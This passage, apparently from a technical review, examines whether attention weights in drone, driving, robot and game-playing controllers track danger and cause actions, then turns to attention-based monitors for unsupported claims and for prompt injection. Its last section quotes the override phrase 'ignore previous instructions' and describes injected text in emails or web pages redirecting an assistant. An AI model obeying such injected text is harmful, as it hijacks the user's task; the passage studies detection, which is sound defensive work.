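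These weights are relative, so they would be the same if all three times were ten times longer. A weight of 0.59 on B is therefore compatible with a collision in 2 seconds or in 20. Adding a fourth obstacle that is also 2 seconds away would lower B's weight to 0.37, although B would be just as dangerous as before. An obstacle moving away has a negative closing speed, so the designer needs a separate rule to give it a weight of zero. Time to collision also assumes constant speeds, which is doubtful for a pedestrian who is about to turn.

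### Designed and learned urgency

Weights that a designer computes from this formula represent urgency by definition, and the only question is how the rest of the controller uses them. Learned weights need more checking. In reinforcement learning, a controller tries out actions, usually in simulation, and training makes those that earn more reward more likely. If collisions reduce the reward, the controller may learn to give more weight to obstacles it is about to hit, but training does not require it to handle danger that way.

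Many systems combine a fixed rule for selecting inputs with learned attention weights. *LEARN* (Chiu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a navigation system for very small drones whose processors have only 192 KB of working memory. Each drone gives a learned policy the positions and velocities of only its two nearest neighbours, and the policy encodes its observations and combines them with a single attention head. The designers' distance rule therefore determines which neighbours the policy can respond to. Two drones flying towards each other at the system's top speed of 2 m/s close at 4 m/s, so the third-nearest neighbour could be 4 m away and one second from impact. The policy would not receive that neighbour's position until it came closer than one of the other two.

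Chiu and colleagues also put urgency into the reward, using a measure that takes braking into account. In simplified form, the safety margin for an obstacle is

$$m_i=\sqrt{2a(d_i-D)}-u_i,$$

where $a$ is the available braking acceleration and $D$ the distance to keep. The square root is the highest speed from which the drone could still stop in time. With $a=1$ m/s² and $D=0$, the margins for A, B and C are 1.5, 0.5 and 3.5 m/s, so B is again the most urgent. In the later stage of training, the policy loses reward when it gets close to the limit or when its thrusts differ from those of a safety filter. In flight, the policy runs without the filter.

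In *Biased-Attention Guided Risk Prediction for Safe Decision-Making at Unsignalized Intersections*, Dong and Guo (2025) use a learned estimate of danger instead of a formula. They are concerned that a penalty for collisions alone gives a driving agent too little to learn from, since an early mistake may lead to a crash only several decisions later. They train a Transformer to estimate the long-term risk of collision from the history of states and decisions, and add this estimate to the reward at every step. The Transformer's attention weights influence how the agent learns but are not part of the policy that drives the car, so a heat map of them would explain the risk estimate rather than the car's acceleration.

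### A robot in a crowd

*Crowd-Robot Interaction* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2018) gives an early and clear example of learned weighting. Its robot has to reach a goal through a moving crowd. An earlier method fed data about people into a recurrent network in order of distance, nearest last, on the assumption that the nearest matter most. Chen and colleagues object that speed and direction also matter.

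The network combines the robot's state, a person's position and velocity, and a coarse map of other people nearby into one vector for each person. It scores each vector by comparing it with the average over the whole crowd. It then uses these scores as attention weights to average a second set of vectors, one per person, into a representation of the crowd. From this average and the robot's own state, the network estimates how much reward the robot can still expect. The reward, which does not include time to collision, is 1 for reaching the goal and −0.25 for a collision, with a smaller penalty for coming within 20 cm of anyone.

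In one crowded scene with five people, the controller gave the highest weight to the person most likely to come close in the next few steps, rather than to the nearest person. It gave a low weight to someone fairly near who was walking away, and the lowest to the most distant person. This is the order one would expect if the controller weighted people by urgency. However, this is only one scene, and what each person was about to do was inferred from their movement, not from a measured time to collision.

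In 500 simulated tests in which people did not react to the robot, the system always reached its goal. The method that processed people in order of distance succeeded in 95% of tests, and one that considered a single person at a time succeeded in 78%. These figures support using attention to combine information about people, but they don't show that weighting the right people caused the improvement. Chen and colleagues did not test a version with equal weights, whereas Wiegreffe and Pinter did so for text classifiers.

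The way the robot chooses its actions also makes the weights harder to interpret. It considers 80 combinations of speed and direction and picks the one with the highest sum of immediate reward and estimated value of the resulting state. Each state puts the robot in a different position relative to the crowd, so the network computes a new set of weights for each one. The choice to slow down or turn depends on differences between the estimated values, but one set of weights shows only how the network combined information about the people for one of those estimates.

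### Attention in a safety constraint

In Tadevosyan, Serpiva and colleagues (2025), in *AttentionSwarm*, attention acts on a safety constraint for small drones. The constraint uses a control barrier function, a quantity $b$ that is positive in safe states and zero at the edge of danger, such as the gap to an obstacle minus a minimum distance. A typical constraint limits how fast $b$ may shrink:

$$\dot b\ge-\gamma b.$$

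If $b$ is 2 m and $\gamma$ is 0.5 per second, the drone may approach at up to 1 m/s. If $\gamma$ is 0.25 per second, the limit drops to 0.5 m/s. AttentionSwarm computes attention weights over the obstacles and passes the weighted average to a small network, which sets the parameters of the barrier function. A high weight on an obstacle doesn't show whether the constraint became tighter or looser, because that depends on the obstacle's value vector and on the small network.

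The main experimental set-up had two drones and one moving obstacle. With a single obstacle, softmax gives

$$\alpha_1=\frac{\exp(e_1)}{\exp(e_1)}=1$$

whether the obstacle is about to hit the drone or is flying away. The query and key have no effect on the result, and training can't improve them either, because the derivative of the weight with respect to its score is $\alpha_1(1-\alpha_1)=0$. As the published algorithm computes weights over obstacles only, attention could not have prioritised anything in this set-up.

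Tadevosyan and colleagues report success rates of 100% with one obstacle and 95% with three in simulated racing. They say attention focuses on the most relevant features, but they report no attention weights and no comparison with equal weights. They also claim in the abstract that barrier functions "formally guarantee safety", but in the method section they describe a soft constraint, which penalises unsafe actions during training without ruling them out.

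An attention sink is a simple way to make the weights depend on absolute danger. Suppose the urgency formula includes a sink, an extra input with a fixed value of 1, alongside the inverse times. The weights of A, B and C are then 0.14, 0.27 and 0.05, and the sink gets 0.54. If all the times were ten times longer, the sink would get 0.92 and the three obstacles would share 0.08. A single obstacle would have a weight of $1/(1+T)$ instead of 1. This weight is 0.33 at 2 seconds and 0.09 at 10 seconds.

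A humanoid robot controller seems to have learned something similar. *Collision-Aware Humanoid Whole-Body Control under Imperfect Tracking Targets* (Gadde, Mailk and colleagues, 2026) uses 37 points on the robot's body and on any object it carries. Each point has its own query and attends to points on the surrounding surfaces or to a sink token. In the paper's pictures of the robot walking past obstacles, the hands attend mostly to the sink while the robot is far from anything relevant, then to an obstacle as the robot approaches it. In one frame, they attend to a wall that is still fairly distant but in the robot's path.

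This controller learned by imitation. For walking, it imitated a program that had exact information about the obstacles and corrected unsafe commands using rules based on barrier functions, so the network learned a designed notion of urgency from examples. In the hardest walking test with free arms, the controller avoided all collisions in 91% of runs, compared with 65% for a version that encoded the whole scene without attention between body and surroundings. The comparison shows that this architecture helps. The pictures of the attention weights look as one would hope, but Gadde and colleagues did not test whether altering the weights would change the robot's movements.

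### Three driving agents with different rewards

*Reward-Conditioned Attention* (Benabdelouahad, Hacini and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed measurements of how attention relates to danger. The study tested whether the reward used in training affects what a driving agent attends to, but did not address whether attention explains the agent's decisions. It compared three agents with the same architecture and training data, all about 97% accurate on a standard driving benchmark.

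The agents receive 280 tokens at each step: 200 for the road, 40 for the eight nearest road users over five time steps, 25 for traffic lights, 10 for the planned route and 5 for the car itself. Sixteen learned query vectors attend to these tokens. Benabdelouahad and colleagues averaged the weights over queries and heads in the first attention layer, then added them up by category.

| Agent | What the reward includes | Scenarios | Route | Road | Other road users |
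|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Penalties for collisions, leaving the road and running red lights | 3 | 7.1% | 63.2% | no figure |
| Minimal | The above, plus following the route and making progress | 50 | 33.5% | 42.7% | 4.2% |
| Complete | The above, plus comfort, speed limit and time to collision | 50 | 16.4% | 52.1% | 5.6% |
| Equal weight for every token | – | – | 3.6% | 71.4% | 14.3% |

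In the complete agent's reward, the penalty for a short time to collision $T$ is

$$0.2\cdot\max\left(0,\,1-\frac{T}{1.5}\right),$$

with $T$ in seconds. It is 0.1 at 0.75 seconds and zero from 1.5 seconds upwards. To measure danger, they used a similar formula with a longer limit,

$$R=1-\frac{\min_j T_j}{3},$$

cut off at 0 and 1. For obstacles A, B and C, the shortest time is 2 seconds, so $R$ is 0.33 even though the agent would pay no penalty. Their calculation of closing speed may miss some dangers. It multiplies the difference between two cars' speeds by the cosine of an angle, apparently the difference in their headings. Two cars driving straight at each other at equal speed would then have a closing speed of zero and count as no risk.

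They tested whether attention to road users rises with $R$ by computing a rank correlation within each scenario of up to eight seconds. Risk varied enough for this in 31 of the complete agent's 50 scenarios. The average correlation was 0.29, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.44. Pooling all time steps from all scenarios gave only 0.09, because that figure also reflects differences between scenarios. For example, a busy street may have higher risk throughout than a quiet one but a lower share of attention on road users because of its layout. The within-scenario figure therefore better measures whether attention changes as risk changes. Controlling for the number of road users nearby hardly affected the correlation, so it doesn't just reflect denser traffic.

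A correlation of 0.29 is modest, and the correlation was negative in at least five scenarios. Benabdelouahad and colleagues also picked out 16 scenarios with correlations above 0.3, in which attention to road users rose from 3.9% at low risk to 6.8% at high risk. Some rise was to be expected in scenarios chosen this way. Road users make up 14% of the tokens, so even at high risk they got less than half the attention that equal weights would have given them. Across all 50 scenarios, a road-user token had an average weight of about 0.14%, compared with 0.26% for a point on the road, though empty slots may have lowered the road-user figure when fewer than eight road users were present.

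The differences in route attention are large, but they are hard to attribute to particular parts of the reward. The complete and minimal agents have the same incentives to follow the route, yet the complete agent gives it half as much attention. If the reward explains this difference, the cause must be the extra terms for comfort, speed and time to collision, but the experiment changed all of them together. The basic agent has no route incentive and, as expected, gave the route the least attention. But that figure comes from only 157 time steps in three scenarios, two of which ended in crashes, although *Reward-Conditioned Attention* claims in its introduction that each agent had 50 scenarios.

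Benabdelouahad and colleagues also report that penalising short times to collision creates a lasting "vigilance prior", meaning more attention to road users even when nothing is wrong. In calm phases, the complete agent gave road users more attention than the minimal agent in 16 of 26 scenarios, by 151% on average. The average excludes the ten scenarios where the difference was absent or reversed, and it includes one where attention rose from 0.6% to 4.2%, an increase of 564%. If each agent were equally likely to give road users more attention in any scenario, one or the other would lead in 16 or more about one time in three. The agents also drove differently, so they didn't face identical situations.

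In some scenarios, the two agents' attention moved in opposite directions. In one, attention's correlation with risk was 0.61 for the complete agent and −0.39 for the minimal agent. Benabdelouahad and colleagues attribute such reversals to the reward because the agents share a random seed. But a different reward changes the whole course of training, so the runs can differ in other ways despite the shared seed. Wiegreffe and Pinter found that retraining a text classifier with a new seed could change its attention considerably. Separating the reward's effect from ordinary variation between runs would require training several agents per reward.

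### Neighbours in a drone swarm

Time to collision also predicts attention in a drone swarm, although it is not the main factor. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Energy Modeling Unifies Versatile Swarm Control*, trained a policy that each drone runs independently, with attention over its six nearest neighbours. They chose the limit of six, and training determined the attention weights. They flew up to 16 real drones and simulated swarms of up to 100.

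To find out what the weights depend on, they trained a second model, made of many small decision trees, to predict each neighbour's weight from its distance, rank, movement and collision risk. They then used SHAP to measure how much each factor contributed to the predictions. Distance and rank mattered most. Weights also rose as time to collision got shorter and as a neighbour turned towards the drone. When the swarm was close to its intended density, the six weights were each about one sixth.

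The weights also rose for neighbours about to hit an obstacle, even when the drone computing the weights was itself safe. This would be useful because such a neighbour may swerve. Time to collision between the two drones alone would not capture this urgency.

The second model explains about 62% of the variation in the weights, and the SHAP values describe that model, not the policy. The factors also overlap. Close neighbours tend to have short times to collision, so it is uncertain how much credit belongs to distance and how much to urgency. Zhou and colleagues claim only that the weights are associated with these factors, and note that they haven't shown that any attention pattern improves the swarm's performance.

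### A drone that attended to distant walls

Attention in a controller that avoids collisions need not follow urgency. In *Interpretable UAV Collision Avoidance using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Thomas, Olshanskyi and colleagues (2021) trained a simulated drone to fly around an enclosed space using a depth camera. Its attention maps showed a relatively large amount of attention on the farthest walls. The inverse-time formula would normally give those walls the least weight.

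The reward offers a possible reason. Let $\beta$ be the distance in metres to the nearest surface in the centre of the image. Unless the drone crashes, which costs 10, its reward at each step is

$$r=\begin{cases}3+\beta/5 & \text{if }\beta>3,\\ -3/(\beta+0.5) & \text{if }\beta<3.\end{cases}$$

The drone gets 5 points when the wall ahead is 10 m away and 4 points when it is 5 m away, but loses 2 points when it is 1 m away. It therefore scores higher by finding the most open direction, which it can locate from the distant walls. Thomas and colleagues also suggest this explanation, but they call the weights in one of their two images "sub-par" because an opening next to the walls would have been a better target.

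The drone nevertheless flew well. Over 1,000 steps in each of three environments, it crashed 0, 1 and 1 times, compared with 8, 5 and 10 times for a drone with an ordinary image network. So attention on distant walls didn't mean that the drone ignored near ones. It may have detected them through features with little attention weight, or through the earlier network layers, which had already combined neighbouring parts of the image. Someone who expected attention to mark the greatest danger would have wrongly rated this drone as less safe than the ordinary one.

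Explanations based on the reward are also easy to find afterwards. If the weights had been on the nearest wall, the penalty for coming close would have explained that just as well. One could test the explanation by training drones with and without the bonus for open space and predicting in advance where their attention would go.

### Tracking danger and causing an action

The basic driving agent shows the opposite mismatch. In one of its three scenarios, the correlation between risk and attention to road users was 0.99, compared with 0.77 for each of the other two agents, but the basic agent crashed after 39 steps while the others completed all 80. A high correlation is easy to reach before a crash, because risk and attention only have to rise together. Still, the attention weights tracked the danger almost perfectly even though the car failed to avoid it.

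An attention weight that rises with danger may not be what causes a controller to brake. An approaching car can raise the weight and also trigger the brakes by a different route through the network. The weight would then rise whenever the controller brakes, and a heat map would look convincing, even though changing the weight would not affect the braking. The recordings do show that the network detects the danger, since its attention scores depend on something related to it.

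The swarm controller's policy receives the attention-weighted average of the neighbours, but by design it also receives the neighbours' states directly as part of its observations. A neighbour with almost no attention weight could therefore still make a drone turn. Recordings of weights and movements can't separate the effects of these two inputs, but changing the weights while keeping the observations fixed could, and Zhou and colleagues call for targeted interventions of this kind.

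## Causal tests of attention in driving and robot policies

Researchers have tested whether attention affects the actions of driving models, game-playing agents and robot arms by changing their inputs or their attention and then measuring what they do.

### Masking the regions a driving model attends to

In *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention* (2017), Kim and Canny trained a network to steer using video from a camera behind a car's windscreen. The network divides each frame into 10 by 20 cells and computes one attention weight per cell with softmax. It multiplies each cell's features by the cell's weight but doesn't add up the results, so later layers still receive each feature's position. Attention did not make the steering less accurate. On one dataset, the average error on new video was between 2.44 and 2.56 degrees, depending on a training setting,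 compared with 2.54 for a network without attention.

The maps highlighted lane markings, guardrails and other cars, but also trees and bushes. Kim and Canny therefore added a procedure called causal filtering:

1. Enlarge the attention map to the size of the frame and smooth it.
2. Draw 500 random points over several frames, with more points where attention is higher.
3. Group nearby points into "blobs" and draw an outline around each one.
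4. Set the pixels inside one outline to zero, run the network again and record how much worse its steering prediction becomes.
5. Do this for every blob, and delete from the map those that make no difference.

On the two datasets for which Kim and Canny give figures, 62% and 58% of the blobs had no effect. These are percentages of the blob count, and blobs can differ in size. A follow-up paper, *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2018), puts the reduction at about 60% of the strongly attended pixels.

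Kim and Canny think the network attends to so much because it has to select regions before it has fully identified what is in them. A bush gets weight because road signs often stand in such places. Blacking out the bush changes nothing, but a stop sign in the same place might make the car brake. Causal filtering therefore tests whether the present contents of a region affect the steering, not whether the model would respond to different contents.

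The filter also tests only highlighted regions, so it can't detect influential ones that the attention map missed. Like other deletion tests, it can understate the influence of redundant inputs, such as lane markings on both sides of the car, because it masks one blob at a time. It also measures how masking affects accuracy, which can differ from how masking affects steering. Suppose the human driver steered by 2 degrees and the network by 4. If masking a blob changes the network's output to 2 degrees, the prediction becomes more accurate, so the filter would discard the blob even though it had doubled the steering angle.

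Training can also produce simpler attention maps directly. Kim and colleagues trained a model to predict acceleration and changes of course, and added an entropy penalty that favours concentrated weights.

| Strength of the penalty | Acceleration error (m/s²) | Course error (degrees) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.29 | 6.06 |
| 10 | 2.33 | 6.10 |
| 100 | 2.68 | 6.17 |
| 1,000 | 5.02 | 6.94 |

The paper calls the loss of accuracy slight, which is fair for the two milder settings, but at the strongest setting the acceleration error more than doubled. An attention map with few highlights is easier to read, but the model may drive worse because it can no longer attend to everything that might matter.

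### Turning saliency maps into testable claims

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined how researchers interpret saliency maps, which are heat maps of the image regions that matter to a network. Researchers compute these maps from gradients, from the effects of masking parts of the image, or from attention weights. In 11 papers about agents that play Atari video games, Atrey and colleagues found 46 claims based on such maps. Forty of the claims explained the agent's behaviour, but only three came with an experiment. None of the nine claims based on attention had one. Some claims were too vague to test, such as one that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

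Atrey and colleagues recommend a fixed form for claims based on saliency, stating which objects are salient, what representation this implies the agent has learned, and what behaviour results from it. An experimenter can then change the game and check whether the prediction holds. They prefer this to masking pixels, because a masked frame may never occur in the game. They tested three hypotheses about an agent they had trained, using ToyBox, a version of Atari games with an editable game state.

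One hypothesis was about Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to remove bricks. Maps often highlight a tunnel through the bricks, and a popular interpretation is that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the highlight should follow the tunnel when the bricks move sideways. Instead, it weakened when the bricks moved left and strengthened when they moved right. Moving the ball and paddle left too did not restore the pattern.

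Another test used Amidar, a maze game in which the displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure. Atrey and colleagues froze the score, counted it down, reset it or replaced it with random numbers. All four changes reduced the agent's reward by different amounts, yet the saliency of the score hardly changed. For one type of saliency map, the correlation between the changes in reward and in saliency was between 0.04 and 0.27. The map correctly showed that the score mattered to the agent, but it gave almost no indication of which changes would reduce the reward most.

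The last hypothesis was that the agent avoids enemies in Amidar by watching those close to it. In saliency maps computed by blurring parts of the image, the correlation between an enemy's distance and its saliency was between −0.19 and −0.32 during normal play, so nearer enemies were somewhat more salient. When Atrey and colleagues moved the enemies, the correlations ranged from −0.13 to 0.13. The driving agent's correlation of 0.29 between attention and risk was about as strong as those in normal play, and it also came only from recordings.

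These experiments tested only one kind of agent and did not examine attention maps. In the tunnel and enemy experiments, Atrey and colleagues also measured how the saliency maps responded, not what the agent did. The Breakout result therefore refutes an interpretation of the map but does not show where the agent aims. Their conclusion that saliency maps are useful for exploring but not for explaining is well supported as a rule of method, but the experiments do not show whether it applies equally to a network that must use attention to see.

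### A game-playing agent with an attention bottleneck

In *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019) built an Atari-playing agent that encodes the screen as 540 positions. Four queries, computed from the agent's memory of the previous step, each produce an attention map and a weighted average of the encoded positions. The deciding part of the network receives only these four averages from the current screen. Mott and colleagues argue that the maps therefore show directly what information the agent uses. The agent still outscored a similar agent without attention, with a median score over 57 games of 407% of a human's, compared with 285%.

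One experiment tested whether attention influences actions by pasting an enemy fish into the picture in the game Seaquest, at a time and place where none appeared in training. The agent attended to the fish, moved towards it and fired. The shot couldn't remove a fish that existed only in the picture, so the agent turned back and fired again. This shows that the agent responds to new objects, but the fish changed the encoded values as well as the attention weights, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of attention. A stricter test would block attention to the fish and check whether the agent still fires.

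Mott and colleagues also set all weights below a tenth of a map's highest weight to zero, rescaled the rest and let the agent play. Its scores were 88% of normal in Breakout, 89% in Ms. Pacman, 98% in Space Invaders and 116% in Seaquest, with uncertainties of 11 to 29 percentage points. This is better evidence than the fish experiment because it changes only the weights and measures scores over whole games. It suggests that the agent can play about as well using only the highlighted positions.

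However, a highlighted position in these maps can contain information about its surroundings and about earlier frames, because a recurrent image network encodes the screen before attention is applied. Some of the maps are also diffuse. If the highest weight is 0.015, the cut-off is 0.0015, which is below the 0.0019 that each position would get if all weights were equal.

The bottleneck doesn't guarantee that interpretations of the attention maps are correct either. Mott and colleagues claim that in Space Invaders the agent places attention on both sides of its ship as "trip wires" and dodges when a bullet crosses one. Atrey and colleagues list this among the claims made without an experiment. In their form, the claim would predict that the ship stops dodging if an experimenter blocks attention at a trip wire as a bullet crosses it.

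### Random blurring in a robot policy

Vision-language-action models take camera images and an instruction and output robot movements. *Embodied Interpretability* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites reports that attention in these models falls mostly on irrelevant areas such as the background, and that the models can output similar movements even when the images are completely masked. The paper proposes the Interventional Significance Score, which measures how much each image patch affects the action.

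The method blurs random sets of patches and runs the policy on each altered set of images. Let $a$ be the action for the clear images and $\hat a_k$ the action under mask $k$. If $b_{ki}$ is 1 when mask $k$ blurs patch $i$ and 0 otherwise, the patch's score is

$$S_i=\frac{1}{Nq}\sum_{k=1}^{N} b_{ki}\,\lVert\hat a_k-a\rVert^2,$$

where $N$ is the number of masks and $q$ the probability of blurring a patch. This is roughly the average squared change in the action over the masks that blur the patch. Zhang and colleagues chose 100 masks and a probability of 0.3. Computing the scores for one frame takes 5.18 seconds, compared with 0.079 seconds for a single action.

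Suppose only patch A matters, and blurring it changes the action by a squared distance of 4. Patch A then scores 4, but every other patch scores about 1.2 instead of zero, because 30% of the masks that blur that patch also blur A. The ranking is still right on average. But with three cameras and 256 patches per image, 100 masks blur each patch only about 30 times, so chance can affect the ranking.

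Zhang and colleagues compared these scores with attention weights in π0.5, a robot model from the company Physical Intelligence. They altered irrelevant parts of the images in 1,000 recorded episodes and measured how much the action, the scores and the attention weights changed. Faithful scores or weights should change more when the action changes more.

| Alteration | Interventional score | Attention weights | Size of patch vectors |
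|---|---|---|---|
| Texture | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Geometry | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| Patches | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.40 |

(The figures are correlations between the change in the action and the change in the map.)

The attention weights did worse than the interventional score but were still quite informative. The comparison also favours the interventional score because that score is computed from squared changes in the action. The test would not detect a map that changes at the right moments but highlights the wrong places.

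The scores also seem to indicate how well the policy copes with new tasks. Zhang and colleagues calculated what share of the highest-scoring patches showed irrelevant things, such as walls or reflections. Across 41 simulated tasks and five random seeds, this share had a correlation of −0.77 with the success rate, the strongest result among five cut-offs for "highest-scoring". The policy had trained on 18 of the 41 tasks, so part of the correlation may reflect the difference between familiar and unfamiliar tasks. To show that reliance on the background causes failures, one would have to reduce that reliance and see whether success improves.

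### Knockouts beside attention maps

In *VLA-Trace*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) applied attention knockout to π0.5 and to OpenVLA, an open-source robot model, as they performed simulated manipulation tasks from the LIBERO benchmark. They blocked the positions that produce actions from attending to the text or the images, or blocked images and text from attending to each other beforehand. The table shows success rates over 200 runs for each group of LIBERO tasks.

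| Model | Blocked | LIBERO-10 | Goal | Spatial | Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Nothing | 93.5% | 96.0% | 98.5% | 99.5% |
| π0.5 | Actions reading text | 39.0% | 96.5% | 99.0% | 98.0% |
| π0.5 | Actions reading images | 0.0% | 4.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| π0.5 | Images and text reading each other | 0.0% | 11.5% | 77.0% | 71.5% |
| π0.5 | Images and text reading each other, actions reading text | 71.5% | 10.5% | 70.5% | 46.0% |
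| OpenVLA | Nothing | 58.0% | 74.5% | 75.5% | 74.0% |
| OpenVLA | Actions reading text | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA | Actions reading images | 1.0% | 16.0% | 44.0% | 32.5% |

The Goal tasks share a scene but have different instructions. π0.5 does these tasks just as well when the action positions can't attend to the text, but success falls to 11.5% when images and text can't attend to each other. The instruction apparently reaches the actions through the image positions, an indirect route that a map of attention from actions to text would not show.

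The LIBERO-10 results show that a knockout can reduce success for reasons other than the information it removes. Blocking attention between images and text reduced success from 93.5% to zero, but also blocking attention from the actions to the text raised it to 71.5%. Missing information can't explain the zero, since the second experiment removed even more. The first knockout probably put the text positions into unfamiliar states that disrupted the actions. The second experiment also shows that π0.5 can do most of these tasks without any information from the instruction, presumably because each scene suggests what to do.

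Shi and colleagues also measured where the action positions attended in LIBERO-10. The most attended patch lay on the robot or a relevant object 96% of the time in OpenVLA and 63% of the time in π0.5. Yet π0.5 depended more on reading the images directly, contrary to what the attention maps might suggest. Blocking that route stopped π0.5 almost completely in all four groups of tasks, while OpenVLA still succeeded in 16% to 44% of runs in three of them.

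Attention maps can also make a policy look better at following instructions than it is. When π0.5 had to turn on a stove and put a moka pot on it, its attention moved from the stove to the pot at about the right time. But Shi and colleagues found that changing the object named in an instruction often had little effect on behaviour, although success fell from 75% to 30% when "moka pot" became "frypan". Attention that moves between objects in the right order is therefore just as compatible with a memorised routine as with following instructions.

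### Actions that change later inputs

A controller's action changes what its sensors pick up next, whereas a film-review classifier's verdict has no effect on the next review it reads. Both Kim and Canny, and Zhang and colleagues, avoided this complication by testing on recordings, where the next frame is the same whatever the model does. This isolates the effect on a single decision, but it can't show how much that effect matters once the controller is driving.

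Suppose a change in attention moves a car 0.1 m to the side every second, and the policy corrects a share $c$ of any existing offset. The offset $y$ from the centre of the lane then follows

$$y_{t+1}=(1-c)\,y_t+0.1.$$

| Response to being off-centre | c | Offset after 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects half the offset each second | 0.5 | 0.2 m |
| Doesn't correct it | 0 | 1.0 m |
| Increases it by a fifth each second | −0.2 | 2.6 m |

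A test on recorded frames would give the same result for all three policies, because the immediate effect is 0.1 m in each case. The last case can occur when a policy has learned only from recordings of good driving and has rarely seen the road from the wrong position.

The size of a change in action is also a poor guide to its importance. A 1 cm shift in a gripper's position usually makes no difference on the way to a cup, but it can make the robot miss the handle when it grasps. Passing an obstacle on the left instead of the right is a large change, but both routes may be equally safe. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, that their score can be misleading when several quite different actions are good.

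Mott et al. and Shi et al. let the policy run, which captures these effects but makes them harder to trace. After the first altered action, the original and altered runs contain different images, so their attention weights can't be compared directly. A failed run also doesn't show when attention mattered. Memory complicates both kinds of test, because a policy that remembers earlier frames may still avoid an obstacle that the experimenter masks for only one frame.

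A proper test therefore has to measure both the immediate effect and the eventual outcome. In a simulator, an experimenter can copy a situation, change the attention weights in one copy for half a second, and then let both copies run on. If $\pi$ is the policy, $o_t$ its input, $\alpha$ and $\alpha'$ the original and altered weights, and $J$ an outcome such as success or the shortest time to collision, the two effects are

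$$\Delta a=\lVert\pi(o_t,\alpha')-\pi(o_t,\alpha)\rVert,\qquad \Delta J=\mathbb{E}[J\mid\alpha']-\mathbb{E}[J\mid\alpha].$$

The experimenter should change the weights of both high-weight and low-weight inputs, and compare each effect with that of an equally large change to the weights of irrelevant inputs. If the weights explain the controller's behaviour, changes to inputs with higher weights should generally have larger effects. Moving an obstacle, rather than changing its weight, is a separate test because it also changes information that reaches the action without passing through attention, as some does in the drone swarm.

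Measuring outcomes takes many runs. With 200 runs per condition and a success rate near 75%, a difference of 8 percentage points can still be due to chance. Crashes are rare, so they take even more runs to measure. An experimenter would need more than 20,000 runs per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from one crash to two per 1,000 runs. The shortest time to collision is usually more practical, since every run provides a value even if nothing crashes.

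## Attention as a signal for monitoring a running system

An explanation has to match what produced the action, but a warning signal only has to predict trouble reliably in the conditions where people use it. For example, if a controller's attention to a car rises whenever a collision is near, that rise can trigger an alarm, even if changing the attention wouldn't affect the braking. This requires attention to differ between failures and successes, and average attention hardly did in Rana's experiment with forbidden words.

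Papers on such detectors usually report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen normal case. A detector that guesses at random scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1.

### Unsupported statements

Language models that summarise a document sometimes add claims the document doesn't support. Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, tried to detect these claims by comparing the model's attention to the document with its attention to the text it has already written. For each head, let $\bar A_{\text{doc}}$ be the average weight on a document token and $\bar A_{\text{new}}$ the average weight on a generated token. The lookback ratio is

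$$\mathrm{LR}=\frac{\bar A_{\text{doc}}}{\bar A_{\text{doc}}+\bar A_{\text{new}}}.$$

Suppose a head spreads 0.75 of its weight over 300 document tokens and 0.25 over 25 generated tokens. The average weight per token is 0.0025 for the document and 0.01 for the generated text. The ratio of the document average to the sum of the two averages is therefore only 0.2, although three quarters of the weight is on the document.

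Chuang and colleagues studied Llama-2-7B-Chat, which has 1,024 heads and therefore 1,024 ratios per generated token. They averaged the ratios over a stretch of text and trained a logistic regression to predict whether it contained an unsupported claim. The labels came from GPT-4o, which agreed with human judgements 97% of the time on a sample of 70 summaries.

| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC, marked passages | AUROC, eight-token windows |
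|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to questions | Other answers | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Answers to questions | Summaries | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Summaries | Other summaries | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Summaries | Answers to questions | 0.82 | 0.66 |

In the first test, the detector received passages that the annotation had already marked as supported or unsupported. A running system has no such marks and must scan the text in windows, and the detector did much worse on windows from a new task. A detector based on the model's hidden states scored 0.95 to 0.97 on windows from its own task but only about 0.58 on the other task, so attention transferred better between tasks.

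In some heads, less attention to the document predicted an unsupported claim, while in others, more attention did. Chuang and colleagues suggest that the second kind keeps the text consistent with what the model has already written. The detector needed both kinds of head to work well. Using it to choose among eight candidate continuations at each step raised the share of correct summaries on another news dataset from 49.0% to 58.6%.

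Moving the detector to a different model is harder. In *LEMON*, Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues (2026) compared Llama-2-7B with Mistral-7B, which both have 32 layers of 32 heads. For one unsupported token, the correlation between the lookback ratios of heads in matching positions was 0.04. They then trained detectors on five language models and tested them on a sixth, rotating through all six. Lookback Lens averaged 0.515, worse than using the probability the model had assigned to each token it wrote (0.598).

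Their own detector, LEMON, treats tokens as points in a network connected by attention weights, and the order of the heads within a layer doesn't affect its result. It averaged 0.694 on the unseen models and added 6% to 8% to the running time of a 13-billion-parameter model. But LEMON also uses token probabilities. It scored 0.656 with attention alone and 0.645 with probabilities alone, so attention adds information, but less than the headline comparison suggests.

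### Injected instructions

An assistant that reads emails or web pages may encounter text from an attacker, such as "ignore previous instructions" followed by a new task. This attack is called prompt injection. Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Tracker*, noticed that such text draws the attention of certain heads away from the user's instruction. Their focus score is

$$F=\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{h\in H}A_h(\text{instruction}),$$

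where $A_h$ is the total weight that head $h$ gives the instruction from the last token of the prompt, and $H$ is a set of selected heads. A score below a threshold raises an alarm.

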